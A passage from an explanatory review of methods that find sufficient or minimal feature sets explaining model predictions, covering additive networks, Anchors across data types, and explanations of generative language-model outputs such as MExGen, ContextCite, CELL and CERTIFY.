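Suppose the network outputs yes when the total is at least zero. The applicant's total is 0.95, and freeing each of the five features could lower it by up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5. Freeing the three weakest features lowers the total by at most 0.6, but freeing the fourth could bring the reduction to 1.2 and push the total below zero. The minimum set therefore keeps two features. If the ordinary loop tested the 0.6 feature first and the 0.3 feature second, it would free both and then have to keep the other three.

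Bassan, Elboher and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the loop, one that tests features in column order and one that tests the least influential features first. Each cell gives the average set size and the average time.

| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | Home-equity loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | 4.0, 36 s | 3.8, 133 s | 5.6, 318 s |
| Loop, column order | 16.6, 635 s | 12.4, 474 s | 15.6, 146 s |
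| Loop, least influential first | 16.3, 637 s | 3.8, 408 s | 9.5, 250 s |

The two-stage method's sets are much smaller in most of these comparisons, though on the credit data the loop finds sets almost as small when given a good order. The paper also reports large gains in speed, but these hold for only two datasets. On the third, the two-stage method was slower than both versions of the loop.

Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples took only 5 seconds on the credit data and 7 on the home-equity data, but just 31 and 25 percent of the resulting sets were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the small networks' outputs. Verification took 26 times as long as sampling on one dataset and 46 times as long on the other, even though this kind of network is unusually well suited to verification.

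Additive networks can't represent interactions between features. They can't learn that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", for example, because each word adds the same amount whatever the other words are. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows each small network to take several features and proves that finding a minimum set then becomes as hard as for neural networks in general, even if the number of features per small network is limited. The paper offers two ways to avoid this difficulty.

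One method works if the features fall into small groups that don't interact with each other. The algorithm treats each group as a unit and still finds a minimum set. The other method replaces sufficiency with a stricter test, which finds the worst output of each small network separately and adds them up. Suppose two small networks share a feature. When it is 0 they output −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can vary. The stricter test adds the two worst outputs to get −4, so the algorithm keeps the feature, even though no input could produce both outputs at once. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

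On all nine tabular datasets, the method for separate groups found smaller sets than either version of the loop, and it was the fastest on seven. For German credit data, it kept 31 percent of the features after 216 seconds, while the better version of the loop kept 55 percent after 1,620 seconds. The stricter test was the fastest on eight datasets but gave the smallest sets on only four. Larger groups quickly become a problem. For a model of bicycle rentals, the method for separate groups solved every case when each small network took up to two or three features, but had much more difficulty with four.

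### Reusing a verifier's work

The remove-and-verify loop runs many similar queries on one network, and most verifiers start each query from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues reuse part of the work from earlier queries. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. A verifier splits each query into cases according to which neurons are active, and it finds combinations that can't lead to a change of label. The method stores these combinations so that later queries can skip them.

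A stored combination remains valid only if the new call allows no inputs that the old one excluded. When an attempt to free a group of features fails, the loop fixes some of them again, so the next call is stricter and can reuse everything stored so far. When an attempt succeeds, the loop moves on to other features, and the stored combinations no longer carry over.

Reuse saved substantial time on two other verification tasks. Finding how much a digit can change before its label changes became 1.35 times as fast, and checking a controller for spacecraft docking became 1.92 times as fast. For sufficient sets on images of traffic signs, the gain was tiny. Only 70 of 1,000 inputs produced anything to reuse, and for these the average set found within the same time limit shrank from 848.5 features to 844.2, or by half a percent. Elsaleh and colleagues argue that the main benefit is faster progress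 after the first 20 seconds or so. Reuse doesn't reduce reliability, since the reused results are proven, but keeping track of them can slow down the start of the search.

### Inputs with thousands of features

Few of these shortcuts have been tried on inputs with many thousands of separate features. The surrogate trees and additive networks were tested on tables, MAnchors on sentences and superpixels, and the verifiers on small images of roughly a thousand pixels. CEM's third experiment, in 2018, used much larger inputs. Each brain scan was a table of correlations between 200 regions, with 40,000 entries. The faster version of Sufficient Input Subsets also handled full-size photographs.

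Both of these methods use gradients, which indicate the effect of every feature at once. Anchors has to test each candidate separately. With 40,000 features, its first round would have 40,000 candidates, which would be very hard to tell apart because fixing a single feature hardly affects the precision. Separating two rules with a precision near one half takes about 1,000 completions. If every candidate needed that many, the first condition alone would take 40 million queries, or about 11 hours at 1,000 queries a second. CEM would still take 18,000 steps, though its pertinent positive would have passed a test on only one completion.

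## What must change from tables to images, text, time series and graphs?

The number of features in an input is partly a matter of choice. A photograph can count as 50,176 pixels or as 50 superpixels, and a heart recording as thousands of readings or as a few dozen segments. The search in Anchors works the same way in each case, because it needs only a list of conditions and a way to draw completions that satisfy them. But someone has to supply both. That means choosing the features, deciding what it means for a feature to be absent, finding a source of completions and settling on the language in which the method states its result. These are common choices:

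| Data | Features | "Absent" means | Source of completions | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Columns, with numbers sorted into bins | Any other value | Other rows | Credit score at most 649 |
| Image | Superpixels | Hidden by an average colour or another picture | Random choice of superpixels to hide | A cut-out of a dog's head |
| Text | Words | A placeholder or a different word | Similar words or a language model | "Not" and "bad" both appear |
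| Time series | Readings, segments or statements about a period | A different course of the signal | Random noise or a simulator | Speed above 45 mph for two seconds |
| Graph | Nodes, edges and their attributes | Edge deleted or attributes randomised | Random deletion or values from other nodes | A group of nodes |
| Concepts, for several types | Objects or topics | The same input without the concept | A generative model | The picture contains a child |

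### Tables

A table's columns are ready-made features, and its other rows provide values to substitute. Anchors still has to sort numeric columns into bins, because a rule that fixed income at exactly 50,000 would apply to almost nobody. Its rules can then use only the bin edges as thresholds.

The bins limit which rules the search can find. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns more than 45,000, and we want to explain the approval of someone who earns 50,000. Half of all applicants earn less than 40,000, a quarter are spread evenly between 40,000 and 60,000, and a quarter earn more than 60,000. With four equally full bins, the most precise income rule that applies to this person is "above 40,000", which has a precision of 0.875, too low for an anchor at a threshold of 0.95. With ten bins, the search can use the rule "above 48,000", which has a precision of 1 and covers 40 percent of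 applicants, close to the 44 percent that the bank's own rule covers. But if a rule has to keep a value within its bin, it covers only a tenth of applicants with ten bins, compared with a quarter with four.

Categorical features also need care. Many models receive marital status as several yes-or-no columns, one for "married", one for "divorced" and so on. A method that replaced the values in these columns separately could create a person who is both married and divorced. Alibi's documentation describes a setting for this encoding that lets the explanation treat marital status as a single feature.

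With these choices, anchors are precise on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on three tabular datasets, with three types of model for each. In seven of the nine combinations, the model gave the predicted label to an average of more than 95 percent of the rows that a rule covered. The lowest average was 93.4 percent. Coverage varied much more, from 1.1 percent for a neural network that predicts reoffending to 28.6 percent for a logistic regression on loans.

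Rules about single columns can't compare one column with another. If a bank refuses people whose debt exceeds half their income, an anchor can only approximate this with one range for debt and another for income. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) uses decision trees with oblique splits, which are conditions on a weighted combination of columns. These splits can express the bank's rule exactly, but a weighted sum of several columns is harder to read than a range. LUX also takes its completions mainly from dense clusters of real data that shape the model's decision boundary, and generates few artificial rows.

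### Images

A single pixel in a photograph means very little, so Anchors uses superpixels. Alibi offers three standard segmentation programs and also accepts a custom function, which can simply divide the image into a grid of rectangles. Its documentation recommends tuning the segmentation, because sensible superpixels make the search faster and the result easier to interpret.

Alibi can hide a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour or by pasting in part of another picture. Filling with the average colour barely changes a uniform patch such as clear blue sky, so the sky will seem irrelevant even if the model relies on it. Pasting in part of another picture removes the sky but produces the strange composites described earlier.

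Ribeiro and colleagues warn that explanations based on these composites can't be used to compare images. One reason is that a superpixel is defined only within its own picture. A rule based on the words "not" and "bad" can be checked on other reviews that contain them, but the seventh superpixel may be a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Coverage also doesn't measure how many other photographs a rule applies to, because it depends only on the rule's length. If each superpixel stays visible with probability one half, a rule with $k$ superpixels has a coverage of $2^{-k}$, whatever they show.

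CEM has a different difficulty with photographs. In an image of a handwritten digit, a black pixel means there is no ink, but in a colour photograph it may be hair or shadow, so brightening it doesn't amount to adding something. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) address this with a variant called CEM-MAF, introduced in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*. They describe a face by named attributes, such as bangs or high cheekbones, and train a classifier to detect each one.

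To find a pertinent negative, CEM-MAF uses a generative model to produce a similar, realistic face that gets a different label. It penalises the loss of any attribute the original face had, so that the change consists of additions, and it favours adding as few as possible. For a pertinent positive, it keeps a small number of superpixels that preserve the label, and penalises any attribute that seems to appear when the rest of the picture is removed. A user can read the result in words, for example that the label would change if the person had bangs. Each new kind of image requires a set of labelled photographs and a good generator, and the explanations can only name attributes that have been labelled.

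### Text

Text already comes divided into words, but no word naturally stands for a missing one. The choice between a placeholder and a real word can decide whether a word appears in the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot was terrible" as negative only because of "terrible", and would otherwise label it positive. Anchors keeps each word with probability one half and replaces the rest. If it uses a placeholder, the empty rule has a precision of 0.5, and Anchors has to add "terrible". If it uses similar words, "terrible" may become "awful" or "dreadful". When 95 percent of the replacements for "terrible" are also negative, the empty rule has a precision of 0.975, and Anchors returns it, meaning that no particular word is needed. Both results are correct for their own completions, because the model needs "terrible" or something like it, but not that exact word.

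A language model can instead choose replacements that fit the sentence. Alibi can do this in two ways. The faster one fills all the gaps at once, independently of each other, so "We flew to New York" could become "We flew to San York" or "We flew to Los Francisco". The slower one fills one gap at a time, taking the earlier choices into account, so it has to run the language model once per gap.

The faster method can also save time by reusing patterns of missing words. In the documentation's example, it draws 100 completions from ten patterns. This cuts the language model's work by 90 percent but makes the completions less varied. It probably also makes the confidence bounds on the precision too narrow, because KL-LUCB treats the 100 completions as independent draws.

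Users can also list words that the language model must never replace, and the documentation's example lists "and", "a" and "but". A protected word is in effect an unstated part of every rule. This is harmless for "a", whereas "but" can determine the sentiment of a sentence. An anchor containing only "love" might then be precise only because every completion contained "but".

Features of a text can be properties of its words, such as their parts of speech, as well as the words themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a program that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, and they included the labels of neighbouring words among the features. One anchor was that "play" is a noun if the word before it is a determiner. This covers "a play", "the play" and "this play" in a single condition, which a rule about particular words can't do.

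To explain a system that answers questions about pictures, "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" varied only the words of the question and kept the picture fixed. The system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "what". The system also answered "dog" to the nonsensical question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The anchor exposes a defect in how the system reads questions, but it can't show which part of the picture led to "dog" because the picture never changed.

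### Word order

A rule that lists words leaves out their order. *REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022; published at AAAI 2025) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors explains both predictions with the same two words, "never" and "fails".

ReX adds conditions about position. In the first sentence "fails" comes directly after "never":

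$$\exists\, j,k:\quad w_j = \text{never} \;\wedge\; w_k = \text{fails} \;\wedge\; k-j = 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th word. In the second sentence the condition is $k-j \ge 2$. A condition can also concern the position of a single word. For the positive sentence "I hate that man but love her", the explanation requires "love" anywhere and "but" in third place or later.

These conditions help only if word order varies among the completions. If "never" always comes right before "fails", adding that condition to a rule changes neither its precision nor its coverage. ReX therefore deletes random words and swaps neighbouring ones before it replaces words in the usual way. Liu and Zhang considered shuffling the whole sentence, but decided that this would slow the search and make the completions too varied for a short rule to describe.

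The ReX paper tests its method on two sentiment classifiers and on a network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary Anchors, then the result with ReX.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, recurrent network | 93.5% / 95.8% | 5.1% / 12.3% | 48 s / 77 s |
| Sentiment, transformer | 91.1% / 94.0% | 5.7% / 14.2% | 63 s / 86 s |
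| Heart recordings, recurrent network | 99.3% / 93.5% | 4.6% / 8.7% | 665 s / 476 s |

Coverage roughly doubled because ReX lets the required words appear anywhere, as long as their relative positions are right, while an ordinary anchor ties each word to its original place. But the test favoured ReX because it drew its inputs from ReX's own perturbation distribution, which includes deletions and swaps that the search for ordinary anchors never produced. For the heart recordings, precision fell by almost six points, and the test set contained only nine anomalies. The evidence for ReX is much stronger for text, where the test set had 2,210 sentences.

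### Signals over time

The heart recordings also show how hard it is to choose features for a time series. Liu and Zhang used single readings from the 20 steps before the anomaly as features, and replaced a reading with a random value close to the original. One explanation was that the network detected an anomaly because of readings 413 and 425, with at least three readings between them. This is shorter than the ordinary anchor, which listed several separate readings, but a doctor would still struggle to use it.

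Grouping consecutive readings into segments gives larger features, as superpixels do for images, and creates similar problems. Someone has to decide where each segment begins and ends, and a replaced segment may not join up with its neighbours, leaving a sudden jump that could itself look like an anomaly. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that for some series, such as stock prices, it is unclear what a realistic perturbation would be.

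Another option is to use statements about a whole period. Chiu, Le Ny and David (2023), in *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems*, combine Anchors with signal temporal logic, a formal language for such statements. Chiu's master's thesis, *Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems* (2022), includes the version they submitted. Its basic conditions are

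$$F_{[a,b]}(s > \mu) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{[a,b]}(s > \mu).$$

The first means that the signal $s$ exceeds $\mu$ at some time between $a$ and $b$, and the second means that it exceeds $\mu$ throughout that interval. There are matching conditions for staying below $\mu$.

Suppose a thermostat switches off if the temperature was above 20 °C at any time in the last two seconds, and the last two readings were 19 and 21. The rule "the second reading was above 20" has perfect precision, but it misses cases in which only the first reading was high. The rule $F_{[0,1]}(s>20)$ includes those cases because it requires only that at least one of the two readings was above 20.

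Chiu creates completions with a simulator instead of overwriting parts of a signal. For a car's automatic transmission, the method sets the throttle to a random value each second, and the simulator computes the resulting engine speed and vehicle speed. If the simulator is accurate, this prevents impossible inputs, such as a car that jumps from 30 to 90 miles an hour between two readings. But the method can't make the simulator produce signals that satisfy a particular rule. If only 3 percent of signals satisfy the rule, a batch of 256 yields about eight that help to estimate its precision.

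The number of possible conditions is also large, because each combination of signal, threshold and time window gives a new one. Chiu therefore replaces beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start from the empty rule and follow the most promising extensions to a rule that the search hasn't tested yet.
2. Simulate a batch of signals and record how often the ones that satisfy this rule lead to the original decision.
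3. Update the estimates for the rule and for the shorter rules that led to it.
4. After many repetitions, commit to the best next condition and continue from there until the precision is high enough.
5. Replace conditions with weaker ones as long as the precision stays above the threshold.

The last step increases coverage. In one test, it weakened the condition "above 35 mph throughout seconds 4 to 26" to "above 35 mph at some time in the first 4 seconds", and precision stayed at 100 percent.

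Chiu tested the method on five alarms with known, fixed rules, such as "the engine exceeded 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds". The search recovered four rules exactly and the fifth almost exactly, taking between 22 minutes and 7 hours. However, it could only choose thresholds from a grid, and the grid always contained the correct value. In an unknown system, the true threshold may lie between two grid points, in which case the recovered rule will be less exact.

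A more realistic test was to explain why a car had shifted from fourth gear to third while overtaking. The anchor had three conditions: the throttle was more than 90 percent open one second earlier, the speed was above 45 mph from four to two seconds earlier, and it was below 70 mph at some time in the last four seconds. Its precision was 99.4 percent. The rule matches the transmission's design, although the search had no information about that design. At higher speeds the car would have stayed in fourth gear, and at lower speeds it would have shifted straight to second.

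Chiu also explained a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In a simulated encounter, the system changed its advice from a strong right turn to a weak one. The anchor required that, within the last four seconds, the other aircraft had been more than 90 degrees off the nose and the distance had at some point exceeded 3,500 metres. Every sampled signal that met these conditions led to the same advice, but the simulations kept both aircraft at constant speed, so the perfect precision applies only to encounters of that kind. The search took about four hours. Chiu left the question of how much the anchors depend on the choice of simulations to future work.

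### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. An explanation method can make an edge absent by deleting it, though the result may be an impossible graph. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Carbon normally forms four bonds, so deleting a bond between two carbon atoms leaves each with only three, and the classifier's input is no longer a stable molecule. Deleting one friendship from a social network leaves a plausible network, but deleting every edge outside an explanation can isolate most of the nodes. A graph neural network computes its output by passing information between neighbouring nodes, and its training data may not have included such a sparse network.

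Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) avoid deletion in *Zorro*, a method for neural networks that label the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each node has attributes, such as the words in a paper. Zorro selects a set of nodes and a set of attributes, keeps the values of the selected attributes at the selected nodes, and replaces all other values with random ones from the dataset, leaving the edges unchanged. It then measures how often the label stays the same, which corresponds to an anchor's precision, and adds nodes or attributes one at a time until this frequency reaches a threshold.

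Zorro keeps all the edges, so it can't show that an edge matters. Suppose a network labels a paper as influential whenever at least ten others cite it. Replacing the words never changes the label, so the empty set has a precision of 1 and the explanation is empty, although the prediction depends entirely on the edges. Random attributes can also produce an impossible graph. If a carbon atom with four bonds gets the attributes of oxygen, which normally forms two, the molecule is just as impossible as one with a missing bond. For molecules, a realistic completion has to change atoms and bonds together.

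### One scheme for every type?

People tend to describe pictures by the objects in them and reviews by their topics. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) uses such concepts as features. Its framework, originally called ConLUX and now UnCLE, keeps the Anchors search and changes only the features and the completions. It adapts LIME, SHAP and LORE (which finds rules with decision trees) in the same way.

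For a photograph, a segmentation model finds the objects and an image generator removes some of them. For a film review, GPT-4o lists a few concepts from a critic's point of view, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the review to include some of them and leave out others. A rule about concepts can be checked on other inputs, since anyone can see whether another photograph contains a child, whereas the seventh superpixel in one photograph has no set counterpart in another.

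For two text classifiers on two datasets, the average coverage of anchors rose from 3.4–4.7 percent to 22.8–24.5 percent. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, coverage rose from 10.5 to 21.8 percent and precision from 75.4 to 93.1 percent. The low starting precision is odd, because Anchors normally accepts a rule only if its precision is at least 95 percent. Perhaps the completions in the test differed from those in the search, or many searches ended without a rule that met this threshold. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from using concepts.

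The completions are another source of error. Liu and colleagues checked whether the generators had followed their instructions, and on average 96.8 percent of the completions had the right concepts. But an anchor at the 0.95 threshold allows exceptions in only 5 percent of cases, so faulty completions could use up more than half of that allowance. For the film reviews and news articles, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and judged the completions, so the check could miss any mistake it made in both steps. The check also didn't cover unrequested changes. A generator that removes a child from a photograph has to invent whatever was behind the child, and that background, rather than the child's absence, may change the model's prediction.

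UnCLE is also slower, because each completion requires a large generative model. Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same time to explain an image classifier. UnCLE was less faithful than the other methods when the time limit was very short, but overtook them as the limit increased. Liu and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable in practice.

UnCLE gets part of the way to a universal scheme by showing that one search can work with concepts in text, images and a mixture of both. But each type of data still needs its own program to find the concepts and its own generator to remove them, and the main experiments don't include tables, time series or graphs. Tables may benefit little, since columns such as age and income are already concepts. A heart recording would first need a generator that can remove a particular kind of irregular beat and leave everything else unchanged.

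Tests that cover several data types are still a poor basis for comparing those types. The MAnchors experiments by Yu and colleagues cover tables, text and images, but they mainly measure speed. The same three researchers also developed UnCLE, so neither study is an independent benchmark. Coverage is the most obvious figure to compare, but it varies widely even within text. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, ordinary anchors averaged 0.17 on film reviews and 0.50 on news articles. Coverage also means different things for different data types. A coverage of 0.25 for a table can mean that a quarter of real applicants satisfy the rule, while for a photograph it may mean only that the rule contains two superpixels.

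## Can these methods explain text that a model generates?

When a model summarises an article or answers a question, there is no label to preserve. Comparing the words in two responses isn't enough to tell whether they mean the same thing, because a paraphrase can share almost no words with the original, while changing one word can contradict it. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining a yes-or-no fact about the output, such as whether a particular word appears in a translation. They left explanations of complex outputs as an open problem.

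Generated text also causes practical problems. The same prompt can produce a different response each time. Prompts often contain whole documents, so there are many more features to test. Queries are slow because the model writes its response piece by piece, and providers may charge for each query. Anchors needed more than eight minutes to explain a Llama model's prediction even when the model only had to choose a label.

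The usual solution is a score $S$ that compares the new response with the original. If $f(x)$ is now a passage of text, a set $A$ is sufficient at a threshold $s$ if

$$S\big(f(x_A; z_{\bar{A}}),\, f(x)\big) \ge s \quad \text{for every } z.$$

A score of 1 for identical labels and 0 for different ones gives back the definition for classifiers.

### Four sentences and one answer

Suppose a prompt contains these four sentences:

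1. The library closes at 6 pm on weekdays.
2. On Fridays the library stays open two hours longer.
3. The café on the ground floor sells sandwiches.
4. The library's Friday closing time is 8 pm.

We ask how late the library is open on Fridays, and the model answers, "The library is open until 8 pm on Fridays." To test a set of sentences, we delete the others and ask again. Sentence 3 never makes a difference, so eight combinations remain. The responses below are invented. Word overlap is the number of words that the new and original responses share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

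| Sentences kept | Response | Word overlap | Still says 8 pm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | The library is open until 8 pm on Fridays. | 1.00 | yes |
| 1, 2 | The library is open until 8 pm on Fridays. | 1.00 | yes |
| 1, 4 | The library is open until 8 pm on Fridays. | 1.00 | yes |
| 2, 4 | The library is open until 8 pm on Fridays. | 1.00 | yes |
| 4 | It closes at 8 pm. | 0.17 | yes |
| 1 | The library is open until 6 pm on Fridays. | 0.80 | no |
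| 2 | The library stays open two hours longer on Fridays. | 0.38 | no |
| none | The text gives no closing time. | 0.07 | no |

If the response only has to keep the closing time, the minimal sufficient sets of sentences are {4} and {1, 2}. If we instead compare responses by word overlap with a threshold of 0.75, the sets are {1} and {2, 4}. This test accepts {1}, which produces a wrong answer, and rejects {4} because the model phrased the right answer differently. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would exclude {1} but still reject {4}.

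Dropping any one sentence leaves the response unchanged, so a method that only tests single removals would conclude that none of the four matters.

### Does the explanation depend on the score?

The example illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that the choice of score can determine the explanation. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare six scores within a framework called MExGen. One of them works only if the model reveals its probabilities. It takes the original response $y$, which consists of $\ell$ tokens (words or parts of words), and averages their log probabilities given the altered prompt $x$:

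$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The other scores need only the text of the new response. BERTScore, for instance, matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Another score uses a model to predict whether one response implies the other.

Averaging stops long responses from scoring worse than short ones, but it can hide an important change. Suppose each of the nine words in the library answer has a probability of 0.95, and dropping sentences 2 and 4 lowers the probability of "8" to 0.05. The probability of the whole response falls from 0.63 to 0.03, while the average probability per word (the geometric mean) falls only from 0.95 to 0.69. Both measures penalise a correct answer that is worded differently, since they use the probability of the original wording.

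In the MExGen experiments, different scores often gave different rankings of which parts of a prompt mattered most. The rankings from BERTScore and from a score based on an auxiliary summarisation model had a correlation of 0.75 for one summarisation model and 0.83 for a question-answering model. Explanations based on log probability performed well on all three scores used to evaluate them, so the researchers recommend log probability when it is available. But when they showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, 55 to 60 percent thought the BERTScore version was more faithful to the model, and about 35 percent chose log probability. The participants could judge only how faithful the explanations looked, so their preference doesn't establish which score is better.

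Luss and colleagues reply that a score only has to mean something to the user. In the library example, whether the response still gives the time as 8 pm is as definite as a class label, and an explanation based on it is clear. The objection is much stronger against general measures of similarity, because a user who asks only whether the response is "similar" hasn't specified which differences matter.

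Another possible reply is that rankings are more stable than scores. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examines recommendations of financial advisers and compares two ways of removing a client's details: leaving them blank and replacing them with contrasting values. The measured importance of the details changed but followed a similar descending pattern. This helps methods that rank features, but it helps less with sufficiency, because whether a set of features passes a threshold depends on the size of the effect.

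### When the same prompt gives different responses

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) presents a method that runs each prompt many times and explains the overall pattern in the responses. A classifier scores every response for one characteristic, such as toxicity. The method then looks for a minimal set of words or sentences whose removal from the prompt lowers the average score, or the share of responses with that characteristic, below a threshold. Each such set is a contrast set for the model and the classifier together.

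In one example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories had a negative sentiment on average, and removing "horrible" made the average positive. But many stories were still negative, so someone who wanted almost none would need a different explanation, or might not find one.

The main experiments used 100 runs per prompt for toxicity but only ten for sentiment and political leaning. Ten is very few for a search that tests many words. Suppose a 12-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 70 percent of the time, whichever word is masked. For each word, the chance of getting fewer than five such articles in ten runs is 4.7 percent. The chance that at least one of the 12 words will wrongly appear to bring the rate below one half is about 44 percent. Retesting the selected words with new runs would catch most of these false explanations.

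Randomness also means that even the whole prompt may not reach the usual precision threshold of 0.95. If the unchanged prompt produces a sufficiently similar response in only 90 percent of runs, keeping all of it gives a precision of 0.90. Using the log probability of the original response avoids this problem because it doesn't require generating a new one.

*XGRAG* (2026) reduces unwanted variation by asking the model for concise answers that rely strictly on the supplied context. Shorter answers make the effect of one removal easier to see. But these instructions may change how the model uses the context, so the explanation may not apply to its ordinary answers.

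### Long prompts on a small budget

MExGen reduces the number of queries by first scoring the prompt's paragraphs or sentences, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its main variant, C-LIME, fits a linear model to about ten altered prompts per part, while LIME by default uses thousands of altered inputs regardless of length. For a text of 20 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 4,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 200, and splitting the top sentence into words leaves 39 parts, which take another 390. C-LIME also removes two or three parts at once, so it could reveal that dropping sentences 1 and 4 of the library text together changes the answer.

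Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and answers from three models. They removed the highest-ranked parts, up to 20 percent of the text, and measured how much the output changed. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP method for text, by 1.0 to 4.0 points in all five combinations of model and dataset. Removing one part at a time came within 0.3 to 3.4 points of C-LIME. These tests show that the top-ranked parts affect the response, but not whether they are enough to produce it.

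*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) aims to find the parts of a supplied text that led a model to make a particular statement. It deletes random sets of sentences from the text and records the probability $p$ of the original statement each time. It then converts $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model using a method that favours weights of zero. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, whose effects often add together.

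The sentences' effects aren't additive in the library example. If we fit an ordinary linear model to the last column of the table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, sentence 4 gets a weight of 3/4, sentences 1 and 2 get 1/4 each, and the constant is 0. The linear model predicts 1/2 for {1, 2}, although that set always preserves the closing time.

The method also holds the earlier part of the response fixed when it explains a later statement. If the response has already given the closing time, the model can repeat it without using the library text, so that text may seem unimportant.

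Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by planting instructions in the text that were meant to take over the response, so the right answer was known. The method ranked these instructions as the most influential part of the text more than 95 percent of the time. In another test, they kept only the highest-ranked sentences and asked the model to answer again. The new answers were closer to the reference answers on two question-answering datasets. This makes the method useful, but because the answers changed, the test doesn't show that the selected sentences were sufficient for the original response.

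### Small edits that change the response

CELL, the successor to CEM's contrastive half, searches for the smallest edit to a prompt that moves a chosen score past a threshold. One score measures whether the new response contradicts the original, and another measures whether it is less helpful. In one case, a model described political trends as complex when the prompt was about "right-wing conservatism", but gave the opposite answer when the prompt was about "conservatism" alone.

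The simple version of the search replaces each word in turn, keeps the most effective replacement and repeats, so a 30-word prompt can take up to 465 queries. The full version has a fixed limit on queries. It starts from several edited prompts, tests variations of each, and gradually concentrates its queries on the most promising ones. In tests on news articles, the number of queries it used levelled off as the articles got longer.

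For 500 prompts to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, single-word replacements led to a less helpful response in 89 percent of cases and to a contradiction in 58 percent. The edits changed an average of 16 and 19 percent of the prompt, respectively. Luss and colleagues also asked a language model to rewrite each prompt so that the new response would contradict the original one. This worked 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 85 percent for CELL in the same test. But CELL could try many edits and check each response, while the language model had one attempt. CELL also generates only one response per edited prompt, so some contradictions may have arisen by chance rather than from the edit.

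### When is the retrieved evidence enough?

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for relevant passages and then have a language model answer from them. Passages can be called sufficient if they are enough for the model to give the same answer, or if they contain enough evidence to establish it. A model that learned the answer in training may need no passages, in which case the empty set is sufficient in the first sense but not in the second.

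Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, look for evidence that is sufficient in the second sense. Their system, CERTIFY, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into the facts it requires. "When did X's mother die?" requires her identity and then her date of death.
2. The system searches for each fact separately and checks that the passages it finds are about the right person or thing.
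3. It answers if the facts it has found lead to an answer. Otherwise, it abstains and names a missing fact.
4. It drops passages one at a time, as long as the answer still follows from the rest.

Adding facts can't invalidate this kind of derivation, so step 4 yields a minimal set, as the remove-and-verify loop does for a classifier. The result still depends on a language model to identify what each passage states.

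An eight-billion-parameter model gave correct answers 80.0 percent of the time when it received only the minimal passages and the derivation, compared with 56.7 percent when it received everything the system had retrieved. For the strongest model tested, the figures were 89.5 and 73.5 percent. Most of the gain seems to come from leaving out the other passages. In a similar comparison without the derivation, the smaller model scored 74.0 percent with the minimal passages and 59.3 percent with all of them. Adding other passages can therefore keep a model from giving an answer that the minimal passages establish.

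These figures cover only the questions that CERTIFY answered. In a paired test on two datasets, it answered 44 and 23 percent of the answerable questions. It also answered about 8 percent of the matching questions for which Zhang and Sun had deleted the necessary evidence, mostly because it wrongly classified a passage as stating the missing fact.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) describes a simpler approach: asking a language model whether the passages are enough to infer the answer. In Zhang and Sun's tests, this was about as accurate as CERTIFY's logic when both judged the same answers. But CERTIFY can also identify what is missing. When the researchers could trace the deleted fact, CERTIFY correctly named it 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for a random guess.

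Long answers are harder to explain because each claim may need different evidence. *SURE-RAG* (2026) splits an answer into claims and checks each against the passages, but its main experiments cover only short answers. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes two small sets of passages per claim, one for supporting evidence and one for refuting evidence. Each set should include at least one relevant passage if the system has retrieved any. This goal is weaker than sufficiency because a claim may need two passages together, as with sentences 1 and 2 of the library text.

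### Which reasoning steps does an answer need?

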